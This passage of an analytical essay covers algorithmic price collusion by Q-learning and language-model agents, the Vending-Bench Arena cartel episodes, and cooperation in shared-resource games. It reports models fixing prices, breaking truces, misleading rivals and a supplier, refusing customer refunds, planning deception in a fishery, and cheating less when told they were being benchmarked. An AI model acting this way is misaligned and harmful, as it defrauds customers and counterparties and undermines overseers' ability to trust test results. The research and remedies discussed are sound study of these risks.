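A program that answers a rival's price cut by lowering its own price may be punishing the rival, or it may just be choosing the most profitable price for that round. In this market, the most profitable one-round reply is about 1.59 when the rival charges 1.74 and about 1.46 when the rival charges 1.43. Programs that had settled at 1.78 charged roughly 1.54 after either cut. That is lower than the best one-round reply to the small cut and higher than the best one-round reply to the deep cut, so the programs seem to have learned the same response to any departure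 from the usual price.

Bad learning does not explain these programs' high prices well. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing a best reply to the other, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of their profit by not playing one. But the same kind of program can raise prices without any threat in a different market or with different settings, as Waltman and Kaymak's did. High prices alone are therefore not enough to tell whether two Q-learning programs have learned badly or are using threats to keep prices up.

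### Language models with a profit instruction

Q-learning is too slow for most shops, but language models can start setting prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model was given the prices from up to the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and it could not send messages.

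A prompt that asks for profit does not guarantee α = 0. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested several models as monopolists. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, abandoned two of its three runs, in one case explaining that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". It seems to have given some weight to the buyers' interests without being asked to. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in every run.

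The main experiment compared two prompts. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore many pricing strategies. The first then repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither suggested cooperating with the rival, retaliating or avoiding a price war.

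Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times. With the second prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the highest possible. The second prompt stated that lower prices sell more, but GPT-4 already had this information, so adding it did not cause the difference. When the two sellers used different prompts, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

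The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a different model, GPT-5.2, and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but average profit was only 43% of the way from Nash profit to monopoly profit. Profits would have been far higher if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs.

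A third prompt, otherwise close to the second, was meant to make the sellers less patient by stating that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), but the models' plans were 1.8 times as likely to include concerns about price wars, perhaps because mentioning the future draws attention to it, even in a prompt that plays it down.

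### Evidence that the sellers avoid price wars

Of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans in the main experiment, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its decision, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences had any effect. They reset finished runs to an early round, deleted the model's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

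The content of the plan matters, because prices moved in opposite directions in the two versions. Deleting the notes could also have changed prices, but it happened in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The price-war sentences had a larger effect under the second prompt (0.058) than under the first (0.020), which suggests that the first prompt already produced most of the caution that the inserted sentence would have added.

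Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. Under the first prompt, when the rival's price was lower by 1, the model's price in the next round was lower by 0.10, and the response lasted because the model's own price was sticky. Under the second prompt, the response was 0.02. They read this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the correlation is weak evidence of punishment, because in this market a selfish seller who always gave the best one-round reply to the rival's last price would respond by about 0.4. Such replies could not explain the price level, however, because two sellers who priced this way would end up at 1.47.

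The same pattern appears in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Fish and colleagues had two models bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned the higher profit from low winning bids, and 0.6% when it mentioned the better chance of winning with a high bid. The seller receives less money when the bidders hold back.

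Sellers of several goods can also avoid competing by dividing the goods between them, as language models did in a Cournot market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Suppose two selfish sellers can each sell two separate goods, each in a market like the earlier quantity market. If they compete in both, they earn 0.222 each. If each leaves one good to the other, they earn 0.25 each, and the price of each good rises from 0.333 to 0.5.

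### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Real competitors rarely run the same model with the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested differences between sellers one at a time, using a smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so some prices might have drifted further in a longer run.

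Their prompts stated δ as a number, unlike the vague instruction about sooner and later profits, and the models set higher prices when δ was higher. Two sellers with δ = 0.95 settled at 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price, while two sellers with δ = 0 settled at 1.47. When one seller had δ = 0.95 and the other had δ = 0, the average price was 1.62.

Theory only partly predicts that last result. If one seller gives no weight to future profit, threats cannot restrain it, and both prices should fall to 1.47. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60, although the impatient one would have earned more at 1.55. So the difference in patience roughly halved the price increase above 1.47.

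Information mattered about as much. When one seller could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price fell to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues predicted that the price would fall, using a simple model in which a seller detects a rival's price cut only with some probability. In that model, a grim trigger that requires a δ of 0.4 when every cut is detected requires 0.57 when only half are.

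Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Keppo and colleagues measure all their prices against the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 and report increases of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the Nash price itself falls as sellers enter. If the other parameters of the demand formula stay the same, the comparison looks like this:

| Sellers | Price reached | Nash price | Monopoly price | Increase over Nash |
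|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

In markets with three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level. With five, prices never converged, and the 1.51 figure is the lowest price any seller charged in the final round, averaged over the runs. Buyers facing five sellers still paid at least 15% more than the Nash price, so the finding that the five did not collude doesn't mean they competed fully.

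Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning program. The two never converged, and the lower of their prices ended 2% above Nash when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it had not. The researchers conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts coordination entirely. That seems too strong for the second case, since 8% is about the markup that remained when agents had different information, and a thousand rounds is very little time for Q-learning. Pairing language models of different sizes did not bring prices down. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one needed more than twice as many rounds to converge but still reached 1.78, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following.

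### The same rival or a new one each time

In most of these experiments, the same sellers meet throughout. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) varied this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Four learning agents traded in pairs in 16 parallel markets for 8,000 rounds. In half of the 40 runs, each agent kept the same partner, and in the other half, the agents changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the price, so α is again certainly 0.

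Keeping the same partner raised average profit during training by 27% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%). The team had registered this effect in advance as its main hypothesis. Profit was higher with the same partner in all twenty comparisons between paired runs, and in 25 further sets of runs with a plain Q-learning program. In an exploratory comparison, one permanent partner raised profits much more than three permanent partners did (23% against 5%).

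Some runs hid the rival's prices from the agent, and others showed them. When prices were hidden, the effect of a permanent partner lasted to the end of training, at 52% of the gap, but by then it was no longer distinguishable from zero in the runs with visible prices. This suggests that threats were not holding prices up when prices were hidden, because the part of the agent that sets the price could not punish a cut it could not see. Arslan and colleagues split the results this way only after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

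The team thinks a likely explanation is what earlier economists called spontaneous coupling. Suppose both sellers happen to try a high price in the same round. Both earn well, so each program raises its estimate of what a high price earns. If this keeps happening, their estimates can drift upwards together without either program reacting to the other. The team tested this explanation with new predictions and about half of them held, so it remains a candidate.

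They also corrected Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut test by subtracting the response that a seller with no plan for the future would have made. In runs where the rival could see the price cut, that response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. It is still unclear whether the rest is real punishment, because the test had only about an even chance of detecting real punishment if it was there.

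Results for language models were mixed. Without training, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters charged more when their partners were permanent in all sixteen sets of runs where the prompt left out the rival's price, but not consistently when the prompt included it. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not their partners changed. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the ones companies would use.

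### Remedies for tacit collusion

Since there is no agreement to prohibit, remedies have to change the software or the market around it. The simplest is to tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues report that sellers based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to such prompts. But the failed attempt to make GPT-4 less patient is a reason for caution about regulating prompts. The instruction looked reasonable, but it made the models write more about price wars and did not change prices. Asking a model whether it would collude is also no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not.

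Testing is more promising because software, unlike a sales manager, can be run again under different conditions. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the industry, for example by forcing a rival's price down to see whether the program punishes the cut. But an authority that looked only for punishment would have found nothing in the runs with hidden prices. Arslan and colleagues flagged most of those prices by checking whether a seller could have earned more by charging something else, which is usually possible when a high price does not rest on a threat. This check would miss a high price that a credible threat does sustain, because that price is the seller's best choice, so an authority would need both tests.

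The operator of an online marketplace can also change the pairings regularly if it decides who trades with whom, which lowered profits in the experiment with permanent partners. This does not help when sellers compete because of their location, such as two petrol stations on the same road. A marketplace can also display cheaper sellers more prominently, an idea that Keppo and colleagues credit to Johnson and others. A price cut then brings in more customers at once, so keeping the price high becomes less attractive. The research behind that proposal used Q-learning programs, and language models may respond differently.

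Governments can act on the conditions that make sellers alike. Keppo and colleagues link their result on information to the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which targeted data sharing among competitors. They also propose that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give rival pricing agents the same objectives. They cite a study by Assad and others, which found that margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This fits the idea that mixed markets are safer for buyers.

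The evidence for limiting price data is less consistent than the evidence for variety. Hiding rivals' prices from one of two language models brought prices down, but Q-learning programs with permanent partners kept earning extra profit when neither could see the other's price. The two experiments differ in many ways. For example, the language model could see its own sales drop when the rival undercut it. A rule against sharing price data would mainly weaken sellers' threats and would do little about high prices that arise without threats.

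None of these remedies adds buyers' payoffs to the agent's objective, so an agent that finds another way to reach a high price still has an incentive to use it. But no seller gains by being the only one to add them.

### High prices without regard for the rival

How altruistic would these sellers look to someone who saw only their prices? In this market, two sellers who play a single round and each put weight α on the other's profit settle at the price p where

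p − 1 = 0.25 / [1 − (1 + α)q]

and q is the share of buyers each of them serves. Solving for α gives the weight that would produce each observed price with no threats and no second round:

| Sellers | Price | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, δ = 0 (Keppo and colleagues) | 1.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.46 |
| Q-learning, most common price (Calvano and colleagues) | 1.78 | 0.64 |
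| GPT-5.2, first prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 1.79 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, δ = 0.95 (Keppo and colleagues) | 1.80 | 0.68 |

The Q-learning programs give no weight to the rival's profit, yet they charge what two sellers would charge if each counted about two thirds of the other's profit as its own. A high price is therefore no evidence that a developer designed an agent to value its rival's profit, or that a language model learned to do so in training.

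The two DeepSeek rows suggest a better test, which is to set δ to 0. A weight on the rival's profit would raise the price even for a seller told to ignore the future, whereas a threat works only on a seller that values later profits. The price fell to the Nash level at δ = 0, so the patient pair's restraint probably came from the prospect of future profits. An instruction to maximise current profit might suppress a weight on the rival's profit that the model would otherwise show, so the test is better at revealing a strong weight than at ruling out a weak one. The test can also suggest a weight where there is none, since Waltman and Kaymak's programs held back their output although they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits or to each other's profits. Measuring what an other-regarding objective adds to prices therefore requires comparing the agent with a selfish one built on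 the same model, in the same market and with the same δ.

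## Simulated vending machine operators that can email one another

Those selfish sellers could not send messages, so each had to infer from prices what its rival would do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, lets its agents write to one another. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. An operator that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

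A version called Vending-Bench Arena puts several operators' machines at the same location. The operators can trade and collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Under the benchmark's system prompt, the model's primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and only the balance at the end of the year counts. This instruction amounts to α = 0 for rivals and γ = 0 for customers.

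In the July 2026 round, according to Inc. Russia, the operators knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because each wrote under a human name. They could also complain about one another to management, which accepted every complaint but never intervened.

### The rounds of 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 faced Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.5. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel by email. The price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the model praised its own "pricing coordination". It also used email to weaken its rivals. It steered them towards expensive suppliers, denied this some simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those that badly needed stock. An agent that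 gave any real weight to its rivals' profits would have had a reason not to do this.

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found that it still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one run in which the model received a proposal to coordinate prices. It considered whether a rival could report it for collusion, concluded that no rule forbade coordination, accepted, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars. In one email, it warned a rival that it and another operator had deeper reserves, asked the rival to return to the agreed prices, and promised to keep to them itself. Unlike the Q-learning programs, Opus 4.8 could announce its punishment in advance.

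Some of its high prices did not come from agreements. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price after sales had stopped, citing "premium positioning". When it turned down a cartel, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

The decline didn't last. In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel that formed. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last, so being eager to collude doesn't guarantee profit.

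Because five games are so few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in a separate business simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since two equally cartel-prone models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high.

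Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do the most harm.

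The July round used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It suggested setting minimum prices and dividing the market by product, and sometimes planned from the start to undercut the others on the most profitable items. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

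Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. A model that made more truces had more chances to break one, so we can't infer from these counts which of the three was least likely to keep a given promise.

The earlier cartels did not recur in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games among those three models, in which none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding and rejected the idea about thirty times. But it was still dishonest in a solo run, where it told one supplier that it was paying another $1.00 per soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. It also refused refunds to customers. Its behaviour therefore looks more like following a rule against cartels than giving weight to other people's payoffs, which should also have made it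 more generous to customers and suppliers.

### A price floor of $2.15

GPT-5.6 Sol started the best-documented agreement in the July round. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost the operators $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14, and Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

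One cent was enough because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, as Andon Labs noted in the May round. To see what the cut was worth, suppose that the location sells 30 bottles a day, that all buyers go to the cheapest machine, and that operators with equal prices share them equally. The profits per day are then:

| | All charge $2.15 | Sol alone charges $2.14 | All charge $2.14 |
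|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's profit | $6.50 | $19.20 | $6.40 |
| Profit of each rival | $6.50 | $0 | $6.40 |
| Total paid by buyers | $64.50 | $64.20 | $64.20 |

Sol gains $12.70 on the first day, its two rivals together lose $13.00, and the buyers save 30 cents. If Sol put a weight α on each rival's profit, the cut would stop being attractive once 13.00α reached 12.70, which happens at

α = 12.70 / 13.00 = 0.98

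Even a very strong altruist would therefore have undercut. In the prisoner's dilemma, α = 2/3 was enough to remove the temptation to defect, because the victim lost more than the defector gained. A one-cent price cut destroys almost no profit but moves it from one machine to another, so only an agent that values its rivals' money almost as much as its own would be indifferent to making the cut. This result hardly depends on the assumption about buyers, since the necessary α would have been 0.95 even if Sol had attracted only half of them.

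Homo moralis would need an even higher κ, 0.99, to keep its price at $2.15 if its only other choice were $2.14. If all three operators cut their prices by a cent, each would lose just ten cents a day, so imagining that everyone does the same gives it little reason not to undercut.

Selfish operators can still keep an agreement if they expect a breach to be punished. A price war down to cost would take $6.50 a day from Sol and wipe out its gain from the breach within two days. Three selfish sellers in the Bertrand market need a δ of about two thirds, and an operator judged only on its balance at the end of the year should value tomorrow's dollar as much as today's. The threat would weaken only near the end of the year, when few days remain to carry it out.

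Opus 5 responded much more mildly by matching the new price. If Kimi K3 also matched it and the price stayed at $2.14, Sol would lose only ten cents a day compared with keeping the agreement, and the punishment would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. With α = 0.5, it would take 31 days, because Sol would value the first day less and would then count the lower profits of all three operators, not only its own. A moderate weight on rivals' profits can thus make a weak punishment considerably more effective, even though it does little to stop a single act of cheating.

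The broken promise alone did little for the buyers, who at $2.14 were still paying 43% more than the wholesale cost of $1.50. They would have benefited substantially only if the operators had kept undercutting one another, and at a cent a day the price would have taken 65 days to reach wholesale cost. The number of broken truces therefore doesn't show how much the operators competed.

### How much a simulation can show

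The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model colludes because it believes that nobody gets hurt, it might behave better with real customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, responded to this objection after the July round by arguing that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. His argument is a good reason to be careful about letting such a model run a real business, but it gives no estimate of how often the model would collude there.

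Awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. In November, the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a quick experiment with a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). The task had nothing to do with markets, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they suggest that there is reason for some doubt about the newest models' good behaviour in a recognisable benchmark, just as people have doubted older models' bad behaviour.

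The small number of games especially limits the September result. A group of operators with a 25% chance of forming a cartel in each game would still have about a 32% chance of forming none in four games. The line-up also changed from round to round, and a cartel needs at least two willing members. GPT-5.5 never accepted a proposal, so a model that met only GPT-5.5 would have formed no cartels, however many it proposed. The separate simulation in June is better evidence about Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 than the difference between the May and June rounds, because it compared the two models over equal numbers of runs.

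A third objection is that the prompt invites price fixing by making money the operator's only goal, whereas a real company would also tell it to obey the law. The prompt surely matters, since it mentions only the operator's own balance and leaves out the customers' interests. But it can't be the whole explanation. Models with the same goal ranged from Opus 5, which took part in cartels in all six of its games, to Opus 5.5, which never did, and training must account for much of that difference.

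### What talk adds between selfish agents

Email was available in every Arena game, so the Arena cannot show what would have happened without it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared language model sellers that could write to one another with sellers that could not. They traded in a continuous double auction, a market in which buyers keep posting bids, sellers keep posting asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever the two meet. Sellers showed a stronger tendency to collude when they could communicate. The tendency also depended on which model played the seller, whether an authority watched the sellers, and whether it pressed them for urgent results.

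A cartel is hard to sustain in a double auction because a seller can undercut the others immediately by accepting the best bid on display, rather than advertising a lower price and waiting for customers. Messages still encouraged collusion in this setting, which suggests that they do more than help sellers who would have coordinated anyway.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and commits nobody to anything. Sol's proposal of a $2.15 price floor was cheap talk. It did not change how much any operator could profit by undercutting the others, so in theory, a selfish operator that expected to meet its rivals only once would have had no reason to keep the promise.

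Repetition changes this because the threat of retaliation can then sustain many different prices, and the sellers have to settle on one. The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so through prices alone, while Sol needed one email. A seller can use a message to name a price, divide up the products or explain what will happen to anyone who cheats, but also to set a trap. Sol's undercutting was so profitable because the others had agreed to stay at $2.15.

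Operators that can trade with one another as well as talk have a stronger way to keep prices up. Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale and offered its rivals discounts on condition that they charged the retail prices it wanted. Such an offer directly affects a rival's profit, because a rival that breaks the agreement loses its discount. In the example above, suppose an operator gets its bottles 20 cents cheaper as long as it respects the floor. If it undercuts, it gains $16.70 on the first day but then loses $2.10 a day, because it has lost the discount and everyone charges $2.14. These losses cancel the gain in 8 days, compared with 127 without the discount. Fable 5 had a similar plan in June, when it wrote of locking a competitor into "a dependent relationship" and controlling the competitor's supply.

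Talking therefore makes collusion easier to start, but selfish agents still need a threat or a bribe to keep it going. If they gave weight to one another's profits, their promises would be more reliable, at customers' expense. For example, Sol would have kept to its own price floor at α = 1.

Messages help buyers in one way, by leaving evidence. An email proposing a minimum price is the kind of direct contact that antitrust enforcers look for. Developers can also train models to refuse such proposals, and Opus 5.5 did refuse them. But neither the evidence nor the refusals protect buyers from tacit collusion.

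## Groups of agents that share a resource

When agents share a resource, most of the harm from one agent taking too much falls on the rest of the group. If each agent gives weight to those losses, they can all end up with more. Sellers who give weight to one another's profits also benefit, but at their customers' expense.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of game to study agents that share a resource. In a shared fishery, each agent decides every month how much to catch, and the remaining fish reproduce. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubles between months, so each agent can catch 10 tons from a full lake and the 50 tons left will grow back to 100 by the next month. In a public-goods game, each player receives some points and chooses how many to contribute to a common pool. The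 experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing.

The two games have the same structure, since a ton of fish left in the lake is like a payment into a pool that doubles. Suppose one agent catches an extra ton. Next month the lake holds two tons less, and the group has to catch two tons less to fill it up again. If all five share that cut equally, the culprit has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the other four have lost 1.6 between them. A selfish agent that expects no retaliation takes the extra ton. An altruist leaves it once 1.6α reaches 0.6, at α = 0.375. With n agents and a growth factor of m, the threshold is

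α = (n − m) / [m(n − 1)]

In the fishery it rises to 0.43 with eight agents and approaches 0.5 in very large groups, because each agent in a larger group gets back less of what it leaves behind.

### Sharing rewards between learning agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2017 work on shared rewards and the 2018 study of inequity aversion both made each agent's reward depend partly on the other agents' payoffs. Later studies have looked at riskier games and at agents that decide whether to share.

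Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied Stag Hunts in which a player who hunts alone loses up to 10 points. Two players who hunt together get 2 points each, and a player who forages gets 1. When the loss is 10, a selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 92% sure that its partner will too. A player that weighs both rewards equally needs to be only 46% sure, and its threshold is half the selfish player's for any size of loss.

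But Wang and colleagues object that it is a strong assumption that somebody has the power to change every agent's reward. They kept the agents selfish and let each give part of its reward to the other. In a single round, a gift never benefits the giver, so agents that have finished learning no longer give, and the game has the same equilibria as before. Gifts made early in training can still reduce the risk of hunting alone, and more pairs learned to hunt together when they could give gifts.

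In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents swap shares in each other's rewards, much as the car rental companies' owners held stakes in rivals. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. When each holds half of the other's reward, both lose 1.5 if only one defects, so each does best by cooperating whatever the other does. In this game, any share above a third is enough to make cooperating the best choice.

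Agents learned to cooperate when they had to split their rewards equally, but learned to defect when they could choose each round whether to split them, with the split taking effect only if both agreed. An agent whose partner is willing to share and cooperate does best by keeping its own reward and defecting. Agents that could trade shares of their rewards also learned to cooperate, but only after long training in which they first drifted towards mutual defection. Trading probably works because a swap stays in force until both agents agree to reverse it, so neither can withdraw just before it defects.

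Kölle and colleagues also tried shares in Cleanup, a game from the inequity aversion study. Agents earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only while an agent removes waste from a river some distance away, and cleaning earns nothing. Two agents without shares earned very little. With shares, they could divide the work, so that one cleaned while the other picked.

### Fishing with prosocial and antisocial models

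Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of changing the reward directly. They used more than 12,000 invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar texts. The texts for the prosocial version described people who use AI chatbots as mostly trying to help others, while those for the antisocial version described the same kinds of people, doing the same kinds of tasks, as mostly wanting to exploit others. In the fishery, the researchers then prompted every agent to maximise its own long-term income, so the instructions amounted to α = 0.

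| Group of five | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original models, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original models, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

Prosocial groups lasted far longer than antisocial ones but did worse than groups of the original model. They may have done worse partly because fine-tuning damaged the models. The fine-tuned models sometimes wrote text in the style of their training documents or answered in the wrong format. Kumar and colleagues gave all the models some extra training, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Comparing prosocial with antisocial groups is therefore fairer than comparing either with the original.

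Believing that people mean well also does not necessarily make a model good at managing a lake. A single prosocial agent among four original models caught 10 tons in the first month, as they did, and followed their catches closely afterwards. A group of five prosocial agents had no original models to follow. In a separate trust game, prosocial models sent $4.30 of their $10 to a person who had exploited previous partners ten times, whereas antisocial models sent almost nothing. A group that trusting might be slow to react when one member overfishes, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

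The single antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. If it had never taken more than that, the other four agents could still have let the lake refill each month by cutting their catches to 6.7 tons each. But this would have rewarded it for overfishing. The game let them punish it only with words or by catching more themselves, and catching more would have emptied the lake sooner.

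In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. When it had promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded that limit the next month 82% of the time. In one run it took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because the excess "can be easily explained away". It took 12 again in the third month and 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed.

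That adds up to about 69 tons, while an agent that took its 10 tons every month for a year would have had 120. This was a poor way to maximise long-term income, so we should not take "antisocial" to mean a competent agent with α = 0. The original models had the same instruction and kept the lake full, as patient selfish agents might.

The antisocial texts also contained some descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, which a model might have imitated. To check this, Kumar and colleagues trained one model on a new antisocial corpus without most of those descriptions and another on texts about misaligned AI. No group containing the first model survived the year, while 5 of the 15 groups containing the second did. Descriptions of people were therefore enough to cause the effect, though texts about misaligned AI can also make a group collapse. One antisocial member also did damage in groups of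 a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but groups of the original OLMo collapsed half the time even without one.

### Agents prompted with a social value orientation

A social value orientation gives the weight more directly, as an angle θ. In a two-player game, θ corresponds to α = tan θ, so 45° means α = 1. In larger groups, the angle usually compares an agent's own payoff with the average payoff of all the others, so an agent at 45° in a group of five gives each of the other four a weight of 0.25.

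The two-player case shows whether a prompted angle works like a weight. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* tests eight language models on the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever stops takes 75% of it and leaves the other player 25%. If a player expects its partner to stop on the next turn, passing at turn n is worthwhile when

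α ≥ (2n − 1) / (2n + 3)

which is 0.2 on the first turn and 0.69 on the fifth. Real altruists should thus stop less often than selfish players, and everyone should stop more readily as the game goes on. The prompted models mostly behaved this way. Higher angles made stopping less likely on every turn except the last turn of a version in which passing at the end left both players with nothing, and there even an altruist should stop.

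The models were less consistent when the researchers didn't assign them a social value orientation. Their measured orientation changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and their behaviour varied between versions of the same product. In the variant that ended with an equal split, GPT-5.1 never stopped, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, stopped from the third turn on.

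In groups, the players with the highest angles did more of the shared work and earned less for themselves. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play Port of Mars, a game in which settlers maintain a shared habitat. Each round, a player divides its time between upkeep and earning points, and everyone loses if the habitat fails. Slumbers and colleagues assigned the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The player at 60° spent about 7 blocks of time per round on upkeep and finished with 4 points on average. The player at −15°, a mildly spiteful angle, spent 3 and finished with 10.

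The habitat survived in 81% of games, and in the games where it didn't, the high-angle players tended to have spent less than usual. Regard for others helped the whole group here, but the players with the least regard for others gained the most. Without the group meeting before each round, survival fell to 71%.

Survival was lowest when the kindest player, at 30° or 60°, was the leader. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that such players already spend almost as much as they can, so leading changes little, while a self-interested leader urges the others to spend more. In one game, the leader at −15° told the group that the habitat's health came first and then privately planned to contribute a minimal amount.

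Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found nearly the opposite in a fishery with eight agents and up to six rounds. Their leaders wrote a policy that all the agents saw before they fished, which gave the leader's orientation much more influence. With GPT-4o, ten runs per type of leader and a prompt that encouraged honesty, the results were:

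| Leader | Weight on the others' average payoff | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Group's total catch | Leader's own catch per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
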